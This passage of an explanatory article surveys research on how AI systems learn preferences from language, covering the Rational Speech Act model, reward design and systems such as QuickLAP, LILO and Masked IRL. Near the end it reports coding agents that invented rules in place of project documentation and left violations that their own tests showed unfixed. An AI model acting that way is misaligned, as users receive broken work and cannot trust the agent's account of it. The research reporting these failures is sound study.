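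Imperatives were probably rare because describing good objects is easier than spelling out the best route. The proportions may differ in a task like booking flights, where an imperative such as "take the Delta one" is easy to say.

Sumers and colleagues then recruited 148 more people to teach one of three programs: the literal learner, the pragmatic learner, or a small neural network trained on the first experiment to predict the teacher's weights directly from the message and what the robot had collected. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds. The researchers also replayed messages from the first experiment to the programs, so the teachers could not react.

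| Learner | Live teacher | Replayed messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The two rules added about eight points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9) and brought a learner with a word list almost level with people. The comparison with people isn't exact, though. Unlike the programs, the human learners saw their score after each round, which gave them information about the objects beyond the teacher's messages. People reading only the messages might have scored lower. On the other hand, the people had to steer with arrow keys against the clock, while the programs only had to choose which objects to collect. The researchers also kept some human pairs that did badly because the learner ignored the messages or the teacher misunderstood the task.

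Another test gave the programs one form of feedback at a time, from many different teachers. With descriptions alone, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal learner 40.6, a much larger gap than in the live game. This makes sense because phrases like "pink circles" appear in descriptions. The pragmatic learner scored 50.4 with evaluations and 31.7 with imperatives.

The neural network learned something like the three forms without being given them. It linked colour words to the matching weights regardless of what the robot had done, and applied praise or criticism to whatever the robot had just collected. It made mistakes on negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad", which were rare in its training data.

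### Language models in place of word lists

Word lists work when feedback covers only three colours and three shapes. Even then, a single score for tone summarises many remarks poorly. The learner splits messages at punctuation, so it would keep "the summary is fine but it buries the result" in one piece and merge the praise and the complaint into one score for the whole summary. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) makes this objection to numerical rewards in general, and adds that feedback can also be emotional or uncertain, as in "I'm not sure, maybe try again?"

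Recent systems give the reading to a language model. The closest successor to the regression is a system for correcting cars and robot arms, which Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *QuickLAP*. A driver nudges the steering wheel and says something like "Stay away from the cones!" One call to a language model marks which features the remark is about. Another proposes a change to each weight, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then combines the words with the nudge:

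new weight = old weight + (σ² × nudge + proposed change) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here "nudge" is how much the steering changed the feature. Λ is how strongly the system resists changing the old weight, and it is very large for features the remark isn't about. The noise variance σ², which Sumers and colleagues fixed at 0.5, now depends on the language model's confidence. With the paper's illustrative settings, at a confidence of 0.9 the system adopts 99% of the proposed change and almost ignores the steering. At 0.2, it adopts 6% of the proposed change and 94% of the change inferred from the steering.

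This handles vague remarks better than misread ones, because a language model can be confident and wrong. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that its confidence is reasonably well calibrated and leave a formal test to future work. As another safeguard, they limit the proposed change to five times the size of the nudge, so no sentence can change the weight of a feature that the steering didn't affect.

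In driving simulations, the error in the learned weights was 0.51 from steering alone. Adding "Be careful" reduced it to 0.28 and "Steer clear of the cone" to 0.17. The language model could tell which feature remarks like "Be careful" referred to only because it was also told what the steering had changed. A version that took the weights from the language model alone did about as well as the full system in simulation, but significantly worse with fifteen non-expert drivers. They gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any feature on the system's list. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it.

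QuickLAP can only reweight features that it already has. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can change the list of features. Given the feedback "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it prompts a language model to check whether the current features cover the complaint. If they don't, the model writes code for a new one, such as distance from the laptop. FLEX then uses separate prompts to decide whether to broaden any feature and whether to drop any. When the researchers instead requested the whole revised list in one prompt, results were erratic. On a scale from 0 (worst behaviour) to 1 (best), the robot scored 0.64 when it only needed to add a feature and 0.99 when it needed to add one and remove another. With separate prompts, FLEX scored at least 0.91 in all seven kinds of scenario. Breaking the interpretation into separate decisions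 therefore still seems to help, even when a language model does the interpreting. But FLEX uses words only to choose features, so it ignores the strength of a request like "stay even further away from the laptop".

Both systems ran on GPT-4o, which is old by now, and current models may need less of this scaffolding.

Another approach skips features and asks a language model to predict choices. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this to tune things like car designs for a person who comments on the results in free text. The language model reads all the comments so far and judges which of two results the person would prefer, for up to 64 pairs per round, and a statistical model learns from those judgements. The system doesn't need to sort remarks by form, since a description and a complaint can both help show which result is better. Asking the language model for numerical scores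 worked less well than asking it for comparisons. In early rounds, one written message could be more useful than 8 to 16 direct comparisons by the person, but the advantage shrank in later rounds. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses a cruder version of this approach to choose a language model for a user. If the user says "I need a cheap model", an auxiliary model marks whether each candidate fits the remark, and those that fit get a bonus.

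The users in the LILO experiments were language models, each given a written description of the preferences to express, so the results provide little evidence about confused or careless speakers. A misreading could also do more damage than the number of labels suggests. If the language model labeling the comparisons misunderstands one comment, it may get dozens of the 64 wrong in the same direction, but the statistical model allows only for independent errors.

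Feedback in ordinary chats differs from feedback in the game. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried a request again and included some feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The game prompted teachers for a message after every round, whereas a satisfied chat user can leave or ask about something else. A system that learns only from what people write will therefore get feedback mostly about its failures.

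Jin and colleagues have a language model rewrite the criticised answer in line with the feedback, then train on the rewrite as preferred to the original, rather than converting these remarks into scores. They discard rewrites that a reward model rates below the original, and found such filtering essential. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Training on feedback from chats improved results on MT-Bench but not on a harder benchmark. The study also assumes that each remark is about the latest answer, although users sometimes mean an earlier one. This is the old problem of finding the target of evaluative feedback, which a better reading of the remark's tone would not solve.

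The system can also put its interpretation into words for the person to correct. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into about ten named dimensions, such as a film's emotional depth. After a person chooses between two films, the system shows what it would infer about their tastes, and they can remove an inference or, in another version, change "love" to "indifferent". Their edits become a prior that pulls the estimated weights towards what they said. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, limiting the system to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and the edits improved them further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles of themselves, but the better predictions are stronger evidence than this preference,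 because Wu's participants readily defended choices they had never made.

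## Inferring lasting preferences from how a request is worded

When Ana asks for "the JetBlue flight", she may be stating a preference that will hold for every later trip, or she may just be using a short phrase to identify one ticket. The regression learner from the shape-collecting game could not distinguish these cases. Other researchers have built listeners that use an explicit model of how people choose their words to infer preferences from what they say.

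### The Rational Speech Act equations

The cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the standard model of this kind, the Rational Speech Act framework, in 2012. Sumers and colleagues set it out in *How to talk so AI will learn* as three equations, in which u is an utterance and w is the state of the world that the speaker wants to convey:

Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ 𝓛(u, w)

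Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

The function 𝓛 equals 1 if the utterance is literally true of a state of the world and 0 if it is false. The literal listener therefore rules out the states that the utterance contradicts and treats the rest alike. The speaker prefers utterances that would make the literal listener more confident of the true state, and β controls how consistently she picks the best one. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the state from the speaker's choice of utterance.

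The cookie example assumed that Alice would say "all" four times out of five if she had eaten all four cookies, and that figure follows from these equations. Suppose "some" and "all" are the only words available. "Some" is true of one, two, three or four cookies, so a literal listener who hears it gives four a probability of 1/4. One who hears "all" gives four a probability of 1. With β at 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so if Alice ate all four, the odds are 1 to 1/4, or four to one, that she says "all". If she ate one, two or three, only "some" is true, so she always says "some". When the pragmatic listener hears "some", the probability that she ate all four is therefore 0.2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2), the same one in sixteen as before. With β at 3, the speaker's odds rise to 64 to 1, and the probability drops to one in 196.

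The result also depends on which alternatives the listener considers. If the speaker could also have said "most", which is true of three or four cookies, a speaker who ate three has a more precise word than "some". With β at 1, this raises the probability that "some" means one or two cookies from 62.5% to 81%.

To learn preferences, the listener lets w stand for the speaker's weights. The third equation then applies Bayes' rule as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, except that the speaker's probabilities now come from a theory of what she is trying to achieve.

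### Pointing at a flight and describing a taste

Most applications of the framework give the speaker one aim, such as getting the listener to pick the right object. In repeated bookings there are two, because the words should get today's flight booked and also help the assistant to book the next one without being told. Lin and colleagues build both into the speaker:

S₁(u | w, options) = α · p_action(u | w, options) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | w)

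In the first term, the traveller finds the flight that scores highest under her weights and chooses words that would lead a simple instruction-following listener to it. The second term is the probability that someone with those weights would use the same words to describe her tastes, regardless of which flights are on the screen. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness".

Suppose two travellers want the same flight, one because it is JetBlue and the other because it is expensive. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify it equally well, so a speaker who only wants to identify the flight uses each phrase half the time. When expressing a preference, the traveller who likes JetBlue says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.9, and the one who likes expensive flights says it with probability 0.1. The listener initially considers the two preferences equally likely,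 then hears "the JetBlue flight".

| Speaker model | Chance a JetBlue fan says it | Chance a fan of expensive flights says it | Resulting probability of a taste for JetBlue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action only (α = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Description only (α = 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |

The mixture limits the listener's confidence. Even if JetBlue fans always used the word "JetBlue" to describe their preferences and fans of expensive flights never did, the equal mixture would give only a 75% probability that the speaker prefers JetBlue, since the speaker may only have been pointing to a flight.

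On another screen, the action can be more informative than the wording. Suppose the JetBlue flight is the cheapest. Someone who prefers expensive flights would be referring to a different flight, so the action-only listener becomes certain that the speaker likes JetBlue. Starting from even odds, the mixture reaches only 93%, because it allows for a speaker whose words don't quite fit the ticket she wants.

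Lin and colleagues tested the model on the flight game, where they collected 2,568 utterances across 813 games. After each utterance, the listener revised its estimate of the player's eight weights. The researchers then generated 1,000 random sets of three flights and checked how often the estimated weights gave the same best flight as the true weights. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

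| Listener | Accuracy on new flights |
| --- | --- |
| Action only | 52.8% |
| Description only | 57.8% |
| Both, in equal mixture | 59.1% |
| Exact knowledge of three random weights, none of the other five | 60.2% |

Adding the action to the description improved the score by only 1.3 points. Modelling the speaker's choice of words helped more. Two versions that mapped a sentence directly to the weights it seemed to match, without calculating how likely a speaker was to choose it over other sentences, scored 53.6% and 52.7%. For example, "No Delta" fits a hypothetical traveller who hates Delta, layovers, early starts and high fares. But she could make many other complaints, so she is less likely to make this one than someone who minds only Delta. A listener that takes this into account will infer that the features the speaker left out probably matter less to them.

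The two sources of evidence help with different remarks. The action-only listener did relatively well on "the cheaper the better", and the description-only listener did relatively well on a long message that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" Actions also became more useful as a game went on, because players kept mentioning the same few strong preferences, while each new flight they chose gave information about all eight features. If the listener were told in each round which reading would work better, accuracy would reach 62.9%. No real listener has that help, and the choice is often hard. A player who writes "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may mention it only to distinguish between two cheap flights.

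Two features of the test probably make the listener look better than it is. The researchers evaluated it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the human players had understood each other best. The scoring also rewarded teaching, because both players gained 25 points for a correct booking, lost 100 for a wrong one and lost 20 for a request for help. A traveller in a hurry has less reason to choose words that will help with later bookings.

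Some of the remaining error came from misunderstanding the request. The instruction-following component identified the right flight only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the rounds it got wrong, the combined listener's lead over the description-only listener after six remarks grew from two points to six. In an application where the user also clicks on the flight, this source of error would largely disappear.

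### Instructions, descriptions and the speaker's horizon

Lin and colleagues fixed α at one half for everyone. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues instead derive the speaker's balance between pointing and describing from the horizon, H, which is the number of decisions she expects the listener to base on her words.

In one example, a guide advises a tourist picking mushrooms. Each mushroom is green (worth 2), red (0) or blue (−2), and also spotted (1), solid (0) or striped (−1). Its value is the sum of these two numbers. The tourist sees three mushrooms at each patch and takes one, but the guide can see only the first patch. An instruction names a mushroom, as in "take the spotted red one". A tourist who follows it literally takes a spotted red mushroom at any patch that has one and picks at random elsewhere. A description gives the value of one feature, as in "green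 is worth 2", which the tourist can use at any patch with a green mushroom.

The guide chooses words to maximise the tourist's average reward:

U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

Here s is the visible patch, U_present is the reward the tourist can expect there after hearing u, and U_future is the average reward across all possible patches. The fraction 1/H plays a similar role to α, but Lin and colleagues mix two kinds of talk, while this speaker weighs two kinds of benefit whenever she chooses an utterance.

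Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2), and the guide is choosing between the two sentences quoted above. The instruction earns 1 at this patch but averages only 0.25 over all possible patches, because two thirds of them don't contain a spotted red mushroom. The description doesn't help at this patch because nothing is green, so the tourist picks at random and can expect −0.67. Over all patches, the description averages about 1.28.

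| Patches the tourist will visit | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is worth 2" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Which sentence is better changes somewhere between two and four patches. In the researchers' full simulation, the guide could choose among nine instructions and thirty descriptions, and it likewise chose only descriptions when the horizon was long.

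A listener can use this pattern in reverse. It usually doesn't know the speaker's horizon, so it infers the horizon and the weights together:

L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

The sum covers the different horizons that could explain the same words. For the guide in the table, with β at 3, a listener that initially thinks one patch and four patches equally likely should put the probability of a one-patch horizon at about 80% after hearing the instruction. If it hears the description instead, it should put the probability of a four-patch horizon at about 99%. A real listener doesn't know the guide's weights, so it has to repeat this calculation for every set of weights it considers possible. An instruction is therefore evidence that the speaker was thinking about the present choice, and the listener should draw only modest conclusions about the future from it.

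Sumers and colleagues then had people play the guide. The 99 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 utterances. About a third of the tourists were visiting one patch, a third two, and a third four. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more, as the theory predicts. The researchers passed each utterance to several listeners and measured the average reward each listener's updated behaviour would earn across all possible patches.

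| Listener | Average future reward |
| --- | --- |
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 |

Picking at random would earn 0 and knowing every value would earn 1.75, so one sentence provided half of the possible benefit. Surprisingly, inferring the horizon did slightly better than knowing it, probably because people didn't follow the theory exactly. The difference was only 0.01, but it was statistically significant. A guide who describes mushrooms to a tourist who will visit only one patch is talking as if the horizon were longer, and a listener that infers the horizon can interpret her words that way.

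Literal obedience also earned less reward than inferring the horizon when the listener could learn from its own experience. In 57% of instructions, the guide named a mushroom that was not the most valuable kind, usually because it was the best one available. A literal listener keeps taking that kind at later patches even after finding a better one. Over 25 picks, a listener without advice earned 12.14 less total reward than perfect choices would have, compared with 10.23 less for the literal listener and 9.55 less for the one that inferred the horizon.

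Participants in this experiment chose their utterances from drop-down menus. Unlike in the flight game, the listeners didn't have to interpret free text, and they had the full list of utterances the speaker chose from. The results therefore concern only the last part of the problem, inferring the speaker's preferences from a sentence that is already fully understood.

### When pragmatic reading backfires

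A pragmatic listener can do worse than a literal one if its model of the speaker is wrong. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated this in the same mushroom task in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. The speaker optimized only for the visible patch, but the listener assumed the speaker had a longer horizon. It therefore took remarks about one choice as general lessons and earned less at future patches than the literal listener did. A listener that inferred the speaker's horizon avoided this risk in the simulation but drew more conservative conclusions. Deployed language models overgeneralize in a similar way when they apply a one-off correction everywhere.

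With human guides, however, the listener that always assumed four patches still beat the literal one by 0.91 to 0.79. Two thirds of the tourists in that experiment were in fact going on to other patches. The listener also assumed a less consistent speaker than in the simulation (β = 3 instead of 10), which reduces the harm from any wrong assumption about her.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied the risk more generally, using demonstrations instead of language. They call a person "literal" if she acts only to get a good result, and "pedagogic" if she acts to teach the robot what she wants. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

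In their example, a robot watches a person cross a park and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal raises the probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes certain of it, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If the person was only walking home, this second robot may be certain of something false. The first robot's mistake with a pedagogic person is milder, because it reaches the right conclusion with too little confidence.

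Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always rank in the same order when person and robot share the same payoff. Writing U(person, robot) for that payoff:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof combines three inequalities. The first holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the payoff. The second holds because the pedagogic person's teaching helps the literal robot at least as much as literal behaviour would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

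The paper concludes that literal interpretation is more robust. This is true of the worst case, but the theorem only ranks the four payoffs and doesn't constrain the gaps between them, so it doesn't settle which robot to build. If the payoffs were 100, 70, 60 and 50, a pedagogic robot would gain 30 with pedagogic people and lose 10 with literal people, compared with a literal robot. It would then be the better choice unless more than three quarters of people were literal.

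The evidence from people was less favourable to the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan reused an experiment in which 60 participants moved through a grid containing safe and dangerous tiles. Some earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would get the learner's points as a bonus. The literal robot inferred the dangers more accurately than the pedagogic robot for both groups, although the difference was not significant for those trying to teach.

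One reason is that people who are trying to teach don't always behave as the pedagogic model predicts. The model was the better fit for only 70% of them. When the researchers simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been the more accurate of the two, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

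Milli and Dragan show that fitting the speaker model more closely to real behaviour can make it better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. Their numerical example can be adapted to flights, with nine remarks from two kinds of traveller.

| Phrase | From JetBlue fans | From fans of expensive flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The JetBlue one" | 2 | 0 |
| "The nice one" | 1 | 2 |
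| "The expensive one" | 0 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B is right about JetBlue fans but reverses the 2 and the 4 for fans of expensive flights, which makes the nine remarks a quarter as probable as they are under model A. Only "the nice one" leaves any doubt about which kind of speaker said it. For that phrase, a listener that starts from even odds and uses model A finds both kinds equally likely. With model B, it finds two-to-one odds that the speaker likes expensive flights, which is the true ratio in the table. Model B gives the right answer here because its error cancels the error in the starting odds. Fans of expensive flights made six of the nine remarks, so the listener should have started from two-to-one odds in their favor, and model A would then have given the true ratio too. A developer who improves only the speaker model could therefore make the listener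 worse, if the old model's flaws had been compensating for a wrong assumption somewhere else.

Separating instructions from descriptions reduces the apparent conflict between these results and the gains in the flight and mushroom experiments. For the 1,203 instructions in the mushroom experiment, Sumers and colleagues found that the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more than the literal listener. The literal listener does poorly on instructions because it treats "take the spotted red one" as a rule about one mushroom and learns nothing about the features. A description already states a feature's weight, and for the 1,569 descriptions the pragmatic listener earned 0.07 less than the literal one.

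That small loss arose because the listener model wrongly assumed that speakers would exaggerate. The modeled speaker chooses whatever statement most increases the tourist's reward, whether or not it is true. If one of three mushrooms is spotted and the tourist has no other information, telling him the true value of spots, 1, leads him to pick it 91% of the time, and telling him 2 leads him to pick it 99.5% of the time. Real participants almost always gave the true value, so the listener discounted accurate statements as possible exaggerations. By these figures, a listener that took descriptions literally and reasoned pragmatically only about instructions would have averaged about 0.97, more than any listener in the experiment.

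### Reading a written reward function the same way

Programmers also leave things out when they write a reward function by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as evidence about what the programmer wants, instead of as its definition. They assume that she had certain situations in mind and wrote something that works well in those:

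P(written function | true weights w, M) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the behaviour it produces in M)

M is the environment the programmer designed the reward function for. The equation is the same as the one for the mushroom guide, apart from the notation. The programmer is the speaker, the reward function is her utterance, and a robot that maximises the function as written is the literal listener. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the true weights. In one of the paper's approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in M under the written function and treats that behaviour as if the programmer had demonstrated it β times, where β is larger when the robot trusts the programmer more.

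Suppose a programmer writes a rule for Ana that gives +1 for JetBlue and −0.5 for each stop, and tests it only on screens where all fares are equal. On those screens, every possible weight on price leads to the same bookings, so the rule contains no evidence about price. The inferred distribution over that weight therefore stays as wide as it was before, whereas an assistant that takes the rule literally will always ignore price.

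The paper's example is a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. Its designer never thought about lava, and there was none in the training environment. When lava appears, a robot that follows the reward function as written may drive through it. The robot that infers the true weights remains uncertain about lava, but this won't keep it out if it maximises the average reward over its possible weights, because it then acts just as it would with one set of average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it sample many sets of weights and plan for the worst of them.

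This robot avoided lava far more often than the literal one, including in tests where it had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings. When two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings on the new terrain, it headed for a target that both sensors identified. It performed worse when a classifier first assigned each square to a known terrain, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

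The experiments were all simulated, with rewards set by the experimenters, so they provide no evidence about how real programmers err. The model assumes that errors are random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work. Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold as much as lava. The researchers expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

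Speech is harder to interpret this way in one respect, because a programmer's test environment is usually on record but nobody records which future choices a speaker had in mind. This is why Sumers and colleagues had to add the unknown horizon. However, a speaker can mention things that are not in sight, such as lava.

### Language models as models of the speaker

The speakers described so far chose from limited lists. Participants in the mushroom experiment had 25 menu options, and Lin and colleagues compared each remark with short phrases from their training data. A language model can serve as the speaker without such a list because it assigns a probability to any string of words.

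Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, used one this way in a program that learns video games from play and from another player's advice:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory of the game, including which events earn points and how to win; E is what the program has experienced; and L is the advice. To find P(L | T), the researchers gave the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B a description of the theory, asked it to write advice for a future player, and calculated the probability that it would write exactly L. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable under a theory in which yellow objects kill the player.

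Any particular sentence has a tiny probability, and Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the language model doesn't describe human speakers accurately. They point out that only the ratios between a message's probabilities under different theories matter. If people write more casually than the model, and this makes their messages a thousand times less probable under every theory, the factor cancels. The error would not cancel if the model made a message too probable under some theories and not others.

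The researchers tested the method on ten games with 120 human players, some of whom received advice. Advice from earlier human players reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. Part of the program's gain came from also using the language model to suggest which rules to consider, and performance dropped when the researchers removed these suggestions.

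About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, an earlier player wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the program that received this warning never touched green blocks in the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average. False warnings are hard to unlearn because people and programs that follow them avoid the experience that would prove them wrong.

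The program also learned more from advice written by other copies of itself than from human advice. Differences in knowledge of the games did not explain this, because the program still learned more from its own advice when the researchers had it write that advice based on the human players' games. Human messages included remarks like "orange is like terminator", which other people could use but the program had difficulty interpreting. The speaker model fits machine-written advice better than the human language it is supposed to explain.

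*CLIPS*, a system described in *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), applies the same idea to instructions. A language model scores how likely an instruction would be under each plan the person might have, and the system combines the scores with what the person has done so far. But Abi Nader and colleagues write that specifying how people generate free-form utterances is "not feasible". Their driving system has no speaker model, so it doesn't compare what the driver said with other things the driver could have said, a comparison that added about six points in the flight game.

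A language model that reads instructions directly may still draw pragmatic inferences, and it then needs to detect when they fail. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this on GPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The models built block structures for two simulated speakers who sometimes left out a colour or a number, and were shown the intended structure after every attempt. If a speaker asks for a blue tower and then for "two blocks" beside it, a listener would naturally infer that these should be blue too. This kind of inference was always right for one speaker but wrong for the other in eight of twelve incomplete instructions.

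All three models made the inference without prompting. With the reliable speaker, they followed it in 98% (GPT), 92.4% (Claude) and 88.8% (Gemini) of incomplete instructions. They also distinguished between the speakers, reporting less confidence with the unreliable one. But when Bila and colleagues let them ask clarifying questions for a small penalty, they made poor use of this distinction. Some questioned both speakers too often, and others guessed instead of asking.

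## Filling gaps in a command and deciding when to ask

The models that built block structures had to either guess a missing colour or take a small penalty to ask about it. An assistant faces a similar choice when a user tells it to "clean up this folder" without saying whether to archive the old files or delete them. The wording doesn't help much, because people who want either result might use the same words. The assistant can use a default, such as always archiving, look for evidence of what this user meant, such as how they tidied the last folder, or ask the user.

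Using a default takes none of the user's time, and a good default limits the damage when it is wrong. If an assistant archives files by default, the user can still delete them later, but deleted files may be unrecoverable. However, a default contains no information about this user. An assistant that archives by default and then records "prefers archiving" has learned from its own guess. The user's silence is only weak evidence that the guess was right, since they may not have looked.

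### Completing "stay away" from a demonstration

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) infers the missing detail from a demonstration that accompanies the command. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring a reward function from behaviour. In the paper's setting, a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and another person, and says "stay away" without saying from what.

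The system prompts GPT-5 with the command, a description of the scene, the path the person demonstrated and the shortest path between the same two points. It asks the model to complete the command to explain how the paths differ. If the demonstrated path bends around a laptop and the shortest path passes close to it, the completed command should be "stay away from the laptop". If the demonstrated path avoids several objects, the model can return several versions, and the system trains on all of them.

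Another language model, GPT-4o, then marks which parts of the scene matter for the completed command. Nineteen numbers describe the scene by giving the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the person, laptop and table. For "stay away from the laptop", only the positions of the hand and the laptop should matter. The marks form a list of ones and zeros called a mask.

Finally, the system trains a reward model to minimise

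total loss = demonstration loss + λ × masking loss

The demonstration loss falls as the model makes the demonstrated paths more probable, with probability given by the same kind of noisy-choice formula as in reward-rational choice. The masking loss is calculated by adding random noise to each number marked irrelevant and penalising any resulting change in the score. This teaches the model that moving the person shouldn't change the score if the command was only about the laptop. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but a single mistake in the mask would then hide something the model needs.

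The researchers simulated people who cared about up to five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. A simulated person could want more of a feature, want less or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case of not caring about any feature. The main measure was the win rate, which is how often the reward model picked the better of two new paths. One baseline, LC-RL, gave the reward model the command as an extra input but used no mask. With clear commands, it needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to do equally well. A version that set the irrelevant numbers to zero needed up to 33% more, and did poorly when a language model supplied the masks.

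The test with ambiguous commands was smaller, covering six preferences, each about a single object. The commands left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"), and GPT-5 recovered the intended command 76.4% of the time. Completing the commands made the masks more selective, raising the share of marked numbers that mattered from 53% to 71%. But it also lowered the share of relevant numbers that were marked from 91% to 88%, because a wrong completion can rule out the object the person meant.

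Masked IRL with completed commands had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL with ambiguous ones. This figure combines the benefits of masking and completion, and is probably optimistic because Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds of completions. They also tested the masks on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. Masked IRL chose paths that fell short of the best available path by 44.8% less than LC-RL's did, but this experiment did not test completing ambiguous commands.

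The method works only if the demonstration contains the missing detail. If the shortest path already stays well clear of the laptop, a person who wants to avoid the laptop may demonstrate that same path, and comparing the demonstration with the shortest path will not show that the laptop matters.

### Finding missing requirements in a project

Software projects also contain evidence about what a command left out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The projects themselves contained enough information for an agent to have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

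In the paper's example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that builds the module as asked will cause those customers to be charged twice.

The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covered at most two of them, and the agent could discover the rest from code, records or test runs. The success rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a full specification. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate, for example, fell from 64% to 11%. Prompting the models to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than as the complete specification, raised the share of requirements they met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 points. Having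 them write a plan before starting did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested.

The agents often failed to use evidence they had. In 25 of 100 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the agent made up a rule instead of using the one in the project's documentation. In another 21, the agent's own test showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it.

Asking would not have helped much in these tasks, because the simulated users didn't know about the missing requirements either. Asking is more useful when the user knows something that isn't in the project.

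### When a question is worth its cost

In the folder example, let p be the probability that the user meant "archive". Archiving is worth 10 if the user meant it and 6 if not, since the folder is at least tidy. Deleting is worth 10 if the user meant it and −100 if not. Asking costs 1 for the user's time, and for now the answer is always clear. The expected results are

archive: 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

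delete: −100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p

ask: 10 − 1 = 9

| Chance that the user meant "archive" | Archive | Delete | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9.6 | −89 | 9 |
| 50% | 8 | −45 | 9 |
| 2% | 6.08 | 7.8 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 6.02 | 9.45 | 9 |

Asking beats archiving when 9 > 6 + 4p, so the assistant should ask when p is between about 0.009 and 0.75. Below that range, it is sure enough that the user meant "delete" that it should delete without asking.

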